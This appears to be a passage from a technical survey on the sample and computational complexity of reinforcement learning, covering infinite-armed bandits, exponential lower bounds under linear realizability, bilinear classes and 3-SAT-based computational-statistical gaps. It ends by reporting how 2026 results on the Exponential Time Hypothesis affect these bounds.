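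This gambler cannot see which kind of machine it has drawn, whereas a crew that discovers a fishing method knows the method is new. One of Kalvit and Zeevi's algorithms draws two new machines and plays each about (2/Δ²) × ln n times, where Δ is the difference between the two kinds' average payouts and n is the total number of plays. With Δ = 0.1 and n = 10,000, that is about 1,840 plays each. If the average payouts differ clearly, the gambler stays with the better machine. Otherwise it discards both, since they may both be good or both bad. Kalvit and Zeevi proved that this works under a condition slightly stronger than requiring an infinite sum.

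When the odds of finding a good action never fall, reducing the probability of failure δ takes relatively few extra tries. *Asymptotically Optimal Pure Exploration for Infinite-Armed Bandits* (Gong and Sellke, 2023) gives a method for finding a machine whose average payout is within ε of the top fraction η of an unlimited supply. The expected number of plays is of order log(1/η) × log(1/δ)/(ηε²). Reducing δ from 0.1 to 0.01 therefore only doubles the number of plays, just as it doubles the search with constant odds from 22 tries to 44.

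In other research, the agent doesn't have to search for new actions because they arrive from outside. *Lifelong Learning with a Changing Action Set* (2019) gives the example of a shop's recommendation system, whose choices grow whenever the shop stocks a new product. The system must adapt quickly, and to do so it relies on the assumption that new actions resemble old ones in some underlying way. In *Tighter Regret Bounds for Contextual Action-Set Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the available actions change from one episode to the next, but the agent can see them. Its question is whether such an agent can match the best possible regret for an ordinary MDP, which is of order √(SAH³K).

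An agent may also have a complete list of actions that is too long to test. *Greedy Is Enough* (2026) considers language-model agents that can call M tools, only k of which matter for the task. In the worst case, any method that does not exploit this sparsity needs a number of samples at least proportional to M. Under a linear model of rewards with d features, the number needed is only of order kd × log(M/k). With 10,000 tools, 10 relevant ones and 10 features, that is about 700, ignoring constant factors. This agent starts with the full list of tools, so it does not face falling odds of discovering one.

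Hou and colleagues did make their agent discover which byte strings work as actions. In one task, the agent had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. It generated between 1.0 and 1.6 million candidate strings in each of three training runs, although its successful test episodes used only seven different commands. The trained agents succeeded in 36 of 60 test episodes. In another task, balancing a pole on a cart, they generated about 2.5 million candidates per run and succeeded in 29 of 60 test episodes. Hou and colleagues did not train an agent with a ready-made list of actions, so it is unclear how much of this effort went into discovering the actions and how much into learning when to use them.

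## Very large state spaces: when exponentially many samples are needed

A bound that is polynomial in |S| is of no use when |S| is exponential in the number of sensors. With 100 on-off sensors instead of 20, the robot from the earlier example has about 10³⁰ states. Visiting each of them once, at a million states a second, would take about 4 × 10¹⁶ years.

But states often resemble each other, so a learner can apply what it learns in one state to others. Theorists model this with a known function φ that describes each state-action pair by d numbers, called its *features*. The aim is a sample bound that is polynomial in d, the horizon H, 1/ε and log(1/δ), and does not depend on |S|.

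### Linear realizability

Let Q*_h(s,a) be the expected reward from step h onwards if the agent takes action a in state s and plays optimally afterwards. Linear realizability is the assumption that, for every step h, some weight vector θ_h satisfies

Q*_h(s,a) = φ(s,a) · θ_h for all s and a,

where the dot product multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. The agent knows the features but not the weights. If it knew the weights, it could play optimally by always choosing the action with the largest dot product.

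With 40 features and 20 steps, there are only 800 unknown weights, however many states there are. Given the optimal values of 40 suitable state-action pairs at each step, the agent could calculate all the others. Noisy values would also suffice, since ordinary regression needs only polynomially many of them. But the agent observes only the rewards of its own episodes. The rewards from step h onward add up to Q*_h(s,a) on average only if the agent plays optimally after taking a in s, and it has not yet learned how to do that.

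### Features that are almost right

*Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) proves that small errors in the features can make learning exponentially slow. In its example, the agent makes a series of two-way choices, and only one path through the tree of choices ends in a reward of 1. With 20 choices there are 2^20 paths, so the agent has to try about half a million on average. Seeing the state doesn't help, because the state only records the choices the agent has made.

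The features are nearly perpendicular vectors, and a high-dimensional space has room for exponentially many of them. In d dimensions, at most d vectors of length 1 can be perpendicular to each other, meaning that the dot product of every pair is zero. But if the dot products can lie between −c and c, the space has room for at least e^(c²d/8) vectors, by the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma. For c = 0.1, 11,100 dimensions hold more than a million.

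Suppose each state-action pair at a given step has its own vector, and let θ_h be the vector of the pair on the winning path. The dot product is then 1 for the winning pair and within 0.1 of zero for every other pair. The true values are 1 and 0, so the dot product is within 0.1 of every optimal value, yet the agent still has to search the tree. For a path of 100 choices, 55,500 features are enough for this accuracy, but there are about 10^30 paths.

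In general, if the features predict values to within κ, the agent may need on the order of min(|S|, 2^H, e^(dκ²/16)) episodes. This is exponential once κ is larger than about √(H/d). The bound holds even if the agent knows all the transitions and the features predict the values of every policy to within κ. Lattimore and Szepesvári later showed that when the features predict every policy's values this well, a learner with a simulator can efficiently get within about √d × κ of optimal, ignoring factors that depend on the horizon. In the larger tree this is about 24, which guarantees nothing when the highest possible reward is 1.

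Du and colleagues point out that almost any random choice of features makes the tree hard in this way. Random features carry no information about the tree. A designer would hope to choose more informative ones, but a small prediction error doesn't show that she has.

Features that represent the optimal *policy* exactly may not help either. Suppose the tree has a single feature, equal to +1 for left and −1 for right. The sign of θ_h then gives the correct choice at step h, so the optimal policy is linear with d = 1. The agent still has to find 20 unknown signs, which have about a million possible combinations.

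Wen and Van Roy showed in 2013 that polynomially many episodes are enough for learning when the optimal values are exactly linear and nothing is random. Every outcome that contradicts the agent's prediction removes one dimension of uncertainty about the weights, so there can be no more such outcomes than there are weights.

### A hidden action and vanishing rewards

This left open the case of exact features and random outcomes. Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári (2020), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions*, proved that learning can take exponentially many samples in this case too, even when the learner can query a simulator at any state and action.

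In a version of the construction with 20 steps and 3,201 features, one feature depends only on the step. The other 3,200 dimensions contain 8.9 million unit vectors, any two of which have a dot product between −1/5 and 1/5. Each action a has its own vector v_a. One action, a*, is the best in every state, but the learner doesn't know which one it is.

A state is the list of actions taken so far, so there are about 10^132 states. Taking a* gives an immediate reward but no further reward for the rest of the episode. Repeating an earlier action gives no reward, either immediately or for the rest of the episode. Every other action extends the list and gives no reward until the last step, where it gives a reward of 1 with a tiny probability.

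The weights are θ = μ × (1, v_a*), where μ = 1/(3 × 2^20), or about one in three million. The features of action a in state s at step h are the number c_h followed by the vector 2^(21−h) × σ(s,a) × v_a, so

Q*_h(s,a) = μ × (c_h + 2^(21−h) × σ(s,a) × v_a · v_a*).

The numbers c_h and σ(s,a) make these values consistent from one step to the next. After a wrong action a, the best the agent can do is take a* in the next state, so the value of a now must equal the value of a* then. This works if

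c_h = c_(h+1) + 0.6 × 2^(20−h), with c_20 = 0.5, and

σ(sa, a′) = 0.6 + 2 × σ(s,a) × v_a · v_a′, with σ = 1 at the first step,

where sa is the list s extended by a. The second formula treats every a′ as if it were the best action, so the features are the same whichever action is actually best and reveal nothing about it. Because the dot products are at most 1/5 in size, σ always stays between 0.2 and 1.

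At the first step, 2^20 × μ is 1/3 and c_1 × μ is about 0.2, so the best action is worth about 0.53 and every other action at most 0.27. The factor of 2^(21−h) halves at each step, and by the last step only the chance of a payment remains, which is below μ for every wrong action. A wrong first action therefore loses at least about 0.26, but the learner can avoid it only by finding out whether some payments at the end have a probability of 0.1μ or 0.9μ.

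We can prove that the learner can't find a* quickly by comparing this MDP with a blank one, in which no action is special and every reward is zero. Until the learner queries a*, it sees a difference only if a payment occurs. The chance that no payment occurs in 898,000 queries is at least (1−μ)^898,000, or about 75 percent. In the blank MDP, these queries cover at most a tenth of the actions, so for some choice of a* the learner probably misses it.

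Together, these facts imply that if a learner picks a* at the first step with at least 72 percent probability, whichever action is best, it needs more than 250,000 queries on average in the worst case. With 40 steps and about 5,800 features, the minimum is 265 billion queries. The general lower bound is the smaller of an exponential in d and a constant times 2^H.

The exponential lower bound depends on the final reward being random. If each final action gave exactly its expected reward, about 3,200 queries would be enough to calculate v_a*, however small the rewards were. The bound also depends on the long horizon. Weisz and colleagues also give a least-squares method that needs on the order of H⁵d^(H+1)/ε² queries, up to logarithmic factors, which is polynomial in d for any fixed number of steps.

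The construction uses millions of actions, but Weisz, Szepesvári and György (2021), in *TensorPlan and the Few Actions Lower Bound for Planning in MDPs*, proved a lower bound that needs only as many actions as the smaller of d^(1/4) and √H, and is exponential in that same quantity. With d = 10,000 features and H = 100 steps, 10 actions are enough, but the exponent is also only of order 10, so the number of queries required becomes large only for much bigger problems.

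If transitions are deterministic and the number of actions is fixed, the TensorPlan algorithm needs only polynomially many queries. The paper that introduced TensorPlan left open whether this is also true when transitions are random.

### When a simulator makes the difference

In the construction above, the best action is only slightly better than the others at the last step. We might avoid the problem by assuming a gap, so that in every state the best action is better than any suboptimal one by at least some constant Δ.

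This works with a simulator. The learner first samples well-chosen state-action pairs at the last step and estimates the weights there until its predictions are within Δ/2 of the true values. It then knows the best action in every last-step state, including states it has never sampled. At the step before, it can therefore take any action and then act optimally, which gives it samples of Q*. It repeats this process backwards to the first step, using polynomially many samples in total.

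*An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap* (Wang, Wang and Kakade, 2021) proved that the gap does not help a learner that has to play each episode from the start. Its MDP again has a hidden best action a* and nearly perpendicular vectors, this time with dot products of at most 1/6 in absolute value. With 4,001 features, the MDP can have about a million actions and as many states, with each state named after the action that leads to it.

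In state b, any action a other than a* and b leads to state a with probability v_b · v_a + 1/3, which lies between 1/6 and 1/2, and otherwise effectively ends the episode. Taking a* always ends it, with a reward of v_b · v_a* + 1/3. Repeating b, the action that led to the current state, also ends it, with a reward of 1/8. In every state, the best action's value exceeds that of any other action by at least 1/24.

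Before the last step, rewards and transitions reveal nothing about a* unless the agent takes it. The rewards at the last step do reveal it, but the agent rarely gets that far. With 21 steps, the agent reaches the last one in at most one episode in a million, and it takes fewer than two actions per episode on average. Averaged over all possible choices of a*, the chance that 100,000 episodes reveal anything about it is at most 28 percent.

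A simulator makes the same problem easy because the learner can go straight to the last step, where about 4,000 queries are enough to calculate all the weights. A weaker simulator that can return only to states the learner has already visited would also be enough. The learner could retry each step until it succeeds, which takes at most six tries on average, so it would reach the last step after an average of at most about 120 tries. By contrast, Wang and colleagues note that for MDPs small enough to list every state, the best known sample bounds are nearly the same with and without a simulator.

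The problem is still hard even if the agent can reach every state. One can change the MDP so that a* leads to a state from which every other state is reachable, and the agent still has to find a* first.

With linear realizability and a gap, either of two further assumptions makes polynomially many samples enough for online learning. The *low-variance* condition limits how unevenly a policy's losses can be spread. Suppose a policy loses 1 on a fraction q of its visits at some step and nothing on the rest. Its average squared loss is then 1/q times the square of its average loss, and the condition requires this ratio to stay below a constant. A constant of 100, for example, rules out losses concentrated on fewer than 1 percent of visits. *Hypercontractivity* similarly limits how concentrated prediction errors can be, and normally distributed features satisfy it. Under either condition, Wang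 and colleagues give an algorithm whose sample bound does not depend on the number of actions. In their hard example, some policies violate both conditions by an exponential factor.

### Conditions that allow polynomial learning

Other positive results assume more about the environment itself. In a *linear MDP*, the expected reward is linear in the features, and so is the expected value of any function of the next state. Therefore, given any estimate of future rewards, the prediction it implies one step earlier is also linear in the features. Linear realizability alone guarantees this only when the estimate is already correct.

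Steier gives a rate of d³H⁴/ε² episodes for this kind of problem, up to logarithmic factors. He calls the assumption linear realizability, but linear realizability alone would not be enough. Every finite MDP is linear if each state-action pair has its own feature, so the earlier example with 10 states and 4 actions has d = 40. With H = 20 and ε = 2, the rate gives 2.6 billion episodes, compared with 80,000 for the optimal rate. The linear rate is useful when 40 features describe a problem with 10^30 states, because it still gives 2.6 billion episodes for the same H and ε.

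*Bellman completeness* is weaker than the linear MDP assumption, requiring only that a step of value iteration always turns a linear function into another linear function. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that adding even one function to a complete class can make it incomplete, so a designer who adds features to be safe may lose the guarantee.

Du, Kakade and colleagues (2021), in *Bilinear Classes*, found a condition that covers most of the known positive results. It concerns the *Bellman error* of a candidate value function, which is the value it predicts for a pair minus the reward received and the value it predicts for the next state. Suppose that V*(s), the optimal value of a state, is also linear in known features. A candidate consists of weights w for Q* and u for V*, and the learner discards any candidate for which the predicted value of some state differs from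 that of its best action. Let w* and u* be the true weights. Since the true values have no Bellman error on average, the candidate's average error on data from any policy is

(w − w*) · (average features of pairs) − (u − u*) · (average features of next states).

This is a dot product of one vector that depends only on the candidate and another that depends only on the policy. If each set has d features, the vectors have 2d dimensions. Whenever the learner's current policy reveals a new kind of error, the data from that policy add a new direction, so few errors can remain after roughly 2d such discoveries. A bilinear class is any problem in which such a dot product bounds the Bellman error and one set of data is enough to estimate the product for every candidate.

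Linearity of both Q* and V* therefore allows polynomial learning, even though linearity of Q* alone does not. But Weisz and colleagues proved that learning can again take exponentially many samples if the linearity holds only in states the agent can reach. When it holds in every state, the learner can also use the features of unreachable states to discard false candidates without taking any actions.

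*Bellman rank*, an older notion from Jiang and others (2017), is the number of dimensions this dot product needs when the candidate chooses the action at the step being checked. It is low for linear MDPs and for some problems with few hidden states, but the number of samples needed also grows with the number of actions.

These conditions are sufficient, but not necessary. Deterministic problems with linear Q*, for example, are easy to learn but need not form a bilinear class. Foster and others looked for a condition that is also necessary in *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making* (2021), which introduces the *decision-estimation coefficient*. The learner chooses a probability distribution over policies, and then faces whichever environment in a given class is worst for that choice. The coefficient is the lowest value the learner can guarantee for

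expected loss of reward − λ × expected information,

where λ is a positive number and information measures how much the observations differ from what the learner's current estimate predicts. The coefficient is small if every costly mistake is also informative.

In the tree with 2^20 paths, suppose the current estimate is that every path gives zero reward. Any distribution over the paths gives some path a probability of at most one in a million. If that path gives a reward of 1, the learner's expected reward is nearly 1 below the best possible and it learns almost nothing, so the coefficient stays above one half until λ reaches the hundreds of thousands.

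Foster and others use the coefficient to prove a lower bound on regret and an upper bound for a general algorithm. The two bounds differ by the error in estimating the environment, which is at most the logarithm of the number of environments in a finite class. *Tight Guarantees for Interactive Decision Making with the Decision-Estimation Coefficient* (2023) tightens the bounds in other ways but does not remove this difference.

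### When every policy has linear values

The assumption that the values of *every* policy are exactly linear in the features is weaker than assuming a linear MDP but stronger than assuming linear Q*. Adding features can break completeness, but not this assumption. Polynomially many samples were already known to be enough for learners with a simulator, and Weisz, György and Szepesvári (2023) proved in *Online RL in Linearly q^π-Realizable MDPs* that they are also enough online.

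Such an MDP need not be linear. Suppose one action pays 1 immediately, while another leads to a state that pays 1 at the next step whatever the agent does. Both actions have the same value under every policy, so they can have the same features even though they lead to different states, which a linear MDP does not allow. Weisz and colleagues showed that the MDP becomes linear if the agent skips the states where the choice of action hardly matters, following any fixed rule through them and adding up the rewards on the way. Their algorithm learns which states to skip as it plays.

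The table shows how many samples learning takes in the worst case when the number of actions can be large.

| Assumption | Simulator for any state | Online play |
|---|---|---|
| Q* linear, with errors above about √(H/d) | exponential | exponential |
| Q* exactly linear | exponential | exponential |
| Q* exactly linear, constant gap | polynomial | exponential |
| Q* exactly linear, nothing random | polynomial | polynomial |
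| Q* and V* exactly linear in all states | polynomial | polynomial |
| Values of every policy exactly linear | polynomial | polynomial |
| Linear MDP | polynomial | polynomial |

The algorithm from 2023 needs few samples but far too much computation. *Frozen Policy Iteration* (Ke, Zhang and Wang, 2026) gives an efficient online algorithm for MDPs with deterministic transitions, though start states and rewards may be random. The main difficulty is that old episodes measure only old policies, and without a simulator the learner may never see the same state again to test a new one. The agent therefore stores only the part of an episode that begins at the last state-action pair it has not yet explored well. It has explored all later states in that episode well enough to fix its policy there permanently, so the stored reward remains valid. Regret over K episodes grows like √(d²H⁶K), up to logarithmic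 factors.

*Computationally Efficient Offline Policy Optimization with All-Policy Linear Realizability* (Zheng, 2026) allows random transitions but studies *offline* learning, in which the agent has only a fixed set of recorded episodes. Because the agent cannot explore, the data must have good coverage, meaning that no policy visits any group of state-action pairs more than C times as often as the policy that collected the data. Zheng's algorithm then needs polynomially many episodes and polynomial computation, and the number of episodes grows with C. In the tree with 20 choices, data from random play have a C of about a million, because a policy that follows the winning path reaches its end about a million times as often as random play does.

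Weaker coverage may not be enough. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (2026) gives an example in which the data cover only part of what the agent might do. The function class has only four candidate value functions, is complete, and contains Q*, yet the number of samples needed grows with 1/Δ², where Δ is the gap, until it reaches about √|S|. When the gap is very small and the state space is very large, there is no useful bound on the number of samples, even if the learner accepts a fairly large error.

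Progress has been slower when only Q* is linear. Ke and colleagues report that existing algorithms need either a fully deterministic system or a gap. Those that rely on a gap also need either a simulator or deterministic transitions with a fixed start. *Computational Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Partial q^π-Realizability* (Karimi and Tan, 2025) proves that the problem can remain NP-hard when values are assumed linear for a limited set of policies. Even when every policy has linear values, no known algorithm for online learning with random transitions is efficient in both samples and computation.

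## Problems that need few samples but exponential computation

When both Q* and V* are linear in known features, a learner needs only polynomially many samples to find a near-optimal policy. But when rewards are random, every known algorithm for computing that policy from the samples takes time exponential in the number of features or in the horizon. If no faster algorithm exists, the problem has a *computational-statistical gap*, meaning that the data determine a good policy but no learner can compute it in polynomial time. Statisticians know of such gaps in other problems, such as finding a hidden group of fully connected points in a large random network.

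Kane, Lovett and colleagues (2022), in *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first proof of such a gap for learners with linear value functions. The proof relies on an assumption about the logic problem 3-SAT.

### 3-SAT, NP and RP

A 3-SAT formula consists of clauses, each joining three variables or their negations with "or", as in "x₁ or not x₂ or x₅". An assignment makes every variable true or false, and it satisfies the formula if at least one part of every clause is true. The 3-SAT problem is to decide whether any assignment satisfies the formula. A formula with 100 variables has 2¹⁰⁰ assignments, about 1.3 × 10³⁰, but checking one takes a single pass through the clauses.

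P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has short evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. RP is the class of yes-or-no problems with a polynomial-time randomized algorithm that never wrongly returns "yes" and, when the correct answer is "yes", returns it at least half the time. Running the algorithm twenty times independently reduces the chance of missing a "yes" to at most about one in a million.

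A reduction turns every instance of one problem into an instance of another, so that solving the new instance answers the old one. If the conversion is fast, a fast algorithm for the second problem gives a fast algorithm for the first. Every problem in NP has a polynomial-time reduction to 3-SAT, so if 3-SAT were in RP, NP would equal RP. Most researchers believe the two classes differ, but nobody has proved it. A proof would also show that P ≠ NP, because P is contained in RP.

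### A formula as an MDP

Kane and colleagues turn a formula with v variables into an MDP in which the agent searches for a satisfying assignment. Suppose the formula has exactly one satisfying assignment, w*. The agent starts with every variable false. In each state it has three actions, each of which flips a different variable in the first clause that the current assignment w violates. Since w* satisfies this clause and w does not, they differ in at least one of the three variables, so at least one action brings the agent a step closer to w*.

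An agent that knew w* would need at most v steps to reach it. In the worst case, only one action in each state is right, as on the quicksand chain, where choosing actions at random takes exponentially long.

The episode ends when the agent reaches w* or has taken H steps. It then earns 1 with probability g and otherwise nothing, where

g(l, w) = (1 − (l + dist(w, w*)) / (H + v))^r.

Here l is the number of steps taken, dist(w, w*) is the number of variables on which the two assignments differ, and r is a whole number that sets the difficulty. A right action raises l by 1 and lowers the distance by 1, so g stays the same, while a wrong action raises both, which lowers g. The best policy therefore always moves towards w*, and the optimal value of every state is g(l, w).

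This value is linear in features that do not reveal w*. If we write "true" as +1 and "false" as −1, the distance is (v − w · w*)/2, so g has the form (a + b × w · w*)^r, where a depends only on l and b is a constant. For r = 2 it expands to

a² + 2ab × (sum of all w_i w*_i) + b² × (sum of all w_i w_j w*_i w*_j).

Each term is the product of a feature, which the agent can compute from its state (such as 2ab × w_i), and an unknown weight, which is the same in every state (such as w*_i). With 100 variables, this gives 1 + 100 + 10,000 = 10,101 features, and in general 2v^r are enough. The transitions are deterministic and no reward comes before the end, so Q* is linear too.

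### Why few samples are enough

A learner with unlimited computing power could solve this MDP with few samples. Given a simulator, it can use three queries to find which variables the actions in a state would flip, and therefore which clause the current assignment violates. It keeps a list of the clauses it has seen, computes an assignment that satisfies all of them, and moves towards this target. If the clause in the current state is already on the list, the target satisfies it and the current assignment does not, so one of the three actions brings the learner closer to the target. If the clause is new, the learner adds it to the list and computes a new target.

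With 100 variables and 430 clauses, the learner needs at most 431 targets and takes at most 100 steps towards each. It therefore reaches w* after visiting at most 43,100 states, which takes about 129,000 queries. But finding each target requires solving a 3-SAT problem, and no known method does this in polynomial time.

### Why a fast learner would solve 3-SAT

Suppose some learner found good policies for all such MDPs in time d^q, where d is the number of features and q is a constant. We could then decide whether a formula is satisfiable by running the learner on the formula's MDP. We can easily compute the transitions and features from the formula, but not the reward after H steps, because its probability depends on the unknown w*.

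Kane and colleagues solve this problem by making that reward so rare that they can replace it with zero. They set H = v^r, so the reward's probability is at most about 1/v^(r²−r). For a learner with q = 1, they choose r = 8. With 100 variables, the MDP has 2 × 10¹⁶ features, and the reward has a probability of at most 10⁻¹¹². A learner that performs 2 × 10¹⁶ operations will almost certainly never see it. In general, the learner's running time grows like v^(rq), while the reward's probability shrinks like 1/v^(r²−r), so for any fixed q, they can choose r large enough that the learner will almost certainly never see the reward.

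An agent that reaches w* by the shortest route receives a reward of 1 almost every time. A policy within 1/4 of optimal must therefore reach w*, and we can check whether its final assignment satisfies the formula. If the formula is unsatisfiable, this check always fails, so the procedure never wrongly answers "yes". If the formula is satisfiable, a learner that fails with probability at most 1/10 in the true MDP gives a procedure that fails with probability at most 1/8.

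For fixed q, the procedure takes polynomial time, of order v^(8q+16q²), which is v^24 for q = 1 and v^80 for q = 2. It handles only formulas with at most one satisfying assignment, but Valiant and Vazirani proved in 1985 that no polynomial-time randomized algorithm solves even these unless NP = RP. Therefore, unless NP = RP, no such algorithm exists for learning when Q* and V* are linear. Kane and colleagues also proved the result for two actions, by splitting each choice among three variables into two successive choices.

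The result holds even when the learner has a simulator for any state, transitions are deterministic, and the learner may fall short of the optimum by any constant below 1.

### The role of noise

The difficulty disappears if the rewards are deterministic. If an episode gave a reward of exactly g, instead of a reward of 1 with probability g, the agent could calculate its distance from w* from a single reward, however small. Each distance gives one linear equation for w*, so about 100 suitable episodes would determine all 100 variables. More generally, Kane and colleagues note in their 2023 paper that an algorithm by Wen and Van Roy solves problems with deterministic transitions and rewards in time of order dH. The random rewards also average g, but the agent would need far too many episodes to estimate g from them.

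### From superpolynomial to exponential time

The NP versus RP result rules out polynomial time but not quasi-polynomial time. To get a stronger lower bound, the 2022 paper uses the *randomized Exponential Time Hypothesis*, which states that, for some constant c > 0, no randomized algorithm solves 3-SAT with v variables in time 2^(cv). Under this hypothesis, it derives a quasi-polynomial lower bound of about d^(log d / log log d). The construction cannot give a much stronger bound, because a learner that runs for more than about d^r steps may start to see nonzero rewards after H steps and use them as hints.

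The 2023 paper makes these rewards exponentially rare. If the reward's probability simply fell exponentially with the number of steps and the distance from w*, the optimal values would no longer be linear in a small number of features, because an exponential function is not a low-degree polynomial in w*.

Kane and colleagues avoid this by dividing the search into rounds of v steps, in which each variable comes up once. As long as the current assignment violates a clause whose three variables have not yet come up in the round, the agent has to flip one of them. Once no such clause remains, it can flip or keep each remaining variable. The probability of the reward is a product with one factor per round, and each factor falls as the agent makes more flips in that round. The factors fall slightly faster in later rounds, so delaying a necessary flip never makes the reward more likely. The factors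 are low-degree polynomials that closely approximate exponentials.

The best policy corrects whatever it can in the current round and everything else in the next, so only two factors of the optimal value depend on w*, and the value remains a low-degree polynomial. With factors of degree 2, there are 2v⁴ features, and the horizon is also of order v⁴.

The forced flips make the reward at the end of the horizon exponentially unlikely. There are on the order of v³ rounds with on the order of v forced flips each, or on the order of v⁴ flips in all. Each flip multiplies the probability of the reward by roughly e^(−1/(3v³)), so by the end this probability is about e^(−cv) for some constant c.

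This works only if the agent keeps violating many clauses. Kane and colleagues therefore use formulas that are either satisfiable or have at least a fixed fraction of their clauses violated by every assignment. Each variable also occurs in a limited number of clauses. The episode ends early if the agent finds an assignment that violates less than that fraction, but such an assignment already proves that the formula is satisfiable. A version of the PCP theorem converts any 3-SAT formula into one of this kind and lengthens it only by logarithmic factors.

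Under the randomized hypothesis, these formulas take time exponential in v, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. Since d and H are both about v⁴, no randomized algorithm can learn a near-optimal policy in time

exp(min(d, H)^(1/4)),

again up to logarithmic factors in the exponent.

### How close the known algorithms come

The 2023 paper also gives two algorithms for MDPs with deterministic transitions and a constant number of actions. One covers the space of possible weights with a fine grid and tests the policy each grid point defines. The number of grid points, and therefore the running time, is exponential in the dimension d.

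The other algorithm, by Ruosong Wang, divides the horizon into √H blocks. It tries every sequence of actions within a block. From one block to the next, it uses linearity to calculate the values of all states from at most d state-action pairs. With three actions and H = 100, a block has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences, compared with about 5 × 10⁴⁷ for the whole horizon. But estimation errors can grow by a factor of up to 2d per block, so the last block needs extremely accurate estimates. The running time is exponential in √H, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent.

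For d = H = 10⁸, ignoring constants and logarithms, the lower bound is e^100 steps and the better of the two algorithms takes e^10,000. If the number of features d may grow quasi-polynomially with H, a variant of the lower bound is exponential in √H, which nearly matches the running time of Wang's algorithm. Kane and colleagues left open whether this bound also holds when d is polynomial in H, and how the running time depends on d when H is polynomial in d.

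### Linear values for a limited set of policies

Computation can become easier if more policies have linear values. If every policy has linear values, a learner with a simulator can find a near-optimal policy in polynomial time. Karimi and Tan studied the intermediate case, where only the policies in a given set have linear values and the learner has to match the best of them.

The first set contains the greedy policies for a second list of known features. Each policy has its own weights and always chooses the action whose features have the highest weighted sum. Finding a policy within 0.05 of the best in this set is NP-hard, even with a simulator, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial time unless P = NP.

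Their other set contains softmax policies, which choose actions at random but favour those with higher weighted sums. They proved that learning for this set takes time exponential in d^(1/3), up to logarithmic factors in the exponent, if the randomized Exponential Time Hypothesis holds. Under that hypothesis, learning can therefore be computationally hard even when infinitely many policies are assumed to have linear values.

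### What changed in October 2026

OpenAI's 3-SAT algorithm was one of two. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another, whose core an internal Claude model found on 16 October with no human input. Like OpenAI's, it counts the satisfying assignments as well as deciding whether there are any. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the running time of both algorithms for n variables as

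2^(O(n × log log n / √log n)).

For every constant c > 0, the exponent is smaller than cn once n is large enough, which refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Both algorithms are deterministic, which is a special case of randomized, so they also refute the randomized version of the hypothesis.

The 2022 and 2023 lower bounds that depend on this hypothesis therefore currently have no valid proof, and neither does the exponential bound for softmax policies. The results that assume NP ≠ RP or P ≠ NP are unaffected, because both new algorithms still take far more than polynomial time.

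The refutation has not led to faster learning algorithms in general, and the best known running times are still exponential. The reductions turn formulas into MDPs, not the reverse, so a better algorithm for 3-SAT does not yield a better learner.

### An older hypothesis

The new algorithms save little. If we set the unstated constant to 1 and use base-2 logarithms, the exponent is 0.66n for n = 2^100 and 0.13n for n = 2^10,000. An exponent of n^0.99 would be 0.5n and n/2^100 at those same values.

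Brunner and colleagues use this difference to recover many of the lost lower bounds. They return to the *Satisfiability Hypothesis*, which Stearns and Hunt proposed in 1990, nine years before the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It states that, for any constant ε > 0, no algorithm running in time 2^(L^(1−ε)) decides whether a formula of length L is satisfiable. (This ε is unrelated to the error in "ε-optimal".) The formula may have clauses of any length, but the paper proves that the hypothesis is equivalent to one about 3-SAT, with the number of variables in place of L. The new algorithms do not contradict it, because their exponent exceeds n^(1−ε) for every fixed ε > 0 once n is large enough.

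Brunner and colleagues also prove a general rule for reductions. Suppose a polynomial-time reduction turns formulas with s variables and clauses into instances of another problem of size at most about s^b. Then, under the Satisfiability Hypothesis, no algorithm solves that problem in time 2^(N^(1/b−ε)), where N is the instance size. The same holds for randomized algorithms under a randomized form of the hypothesis, in which an algorithm must be right with probability at least 2/3.

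The paper does not discuss reinforcement learning, but one can infer a consequence of its results for the 2023 lower bound. Suppose a learner ran in time 2^(N^(1/4−ε)), where N is the smaller of d and H. For a formula with v variables, N is about v⁴ up to logarithmic factors, so the learner would take about 2^(v^(1−4ε)) time. It would almost certainly finish without seeing the exponentially rare rewards, so it could decide whether the formula is satisfiable. The formulas in this construction are only slightly longer than the 3-SAT formulas they come from, so deciding satisfiability this fast would contradict the randomized Satisfiability Hypothesis. The exponent 1/4 in the lower bound therefore becomes 1/4 − ε for every constant ε > 0.

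For d = H = 10⁸ and ε = 0.01, again ignoring constants and logarithms, N^(1/4) is 100 and N^(0.24) is 83. The loss is small, and the bound is still exponential in a power of d and H. The same argument turns the exponent 1/2 in the horizon bound into 1/2 − ε, and that bound still nearly matches Wang's algorithm. It should also turn Karimi and Tan's 1/3 into 1/3 − ε if their MDPs have about v³ features, as the exponent suggests.

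| Lower bound on computation | Original assumption | Position since October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No polynomial time, Q* and V* linear | NP ≠ RP | unchanged |
| No polynomial time, greedy policies linear | P ≠ NP | unchanged |
| Exponential in min(d, H)^(1/4) | randomized Exponential Time Hypothesis | exponent 1/4 − ε under the randomized Satisfiability Hypothesis (inferred) |
| Exponential in √H, very many features | randomized Exponential Time Hypothesis | exponent 1/2 − ε under the same hypothesis (inferred) |
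| Exponential in d^(1/3), softmax policies linear | randomized Exponential Time Hypothesis | probably 1/3 − ε under the same hypothesis (inferred) |

The older hypothesis cannot restore every bound exactly. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, points out that the hypothesis rules out an exponent of s^0.99 but allows one of s/log s. It therefore cannot separate exponents that differ only by a logarithmic factor, and Molter derives some of the finer bounds for graph problems from a different assumption. This matters little for the learning bounds, which already ignored logarithmic factors.

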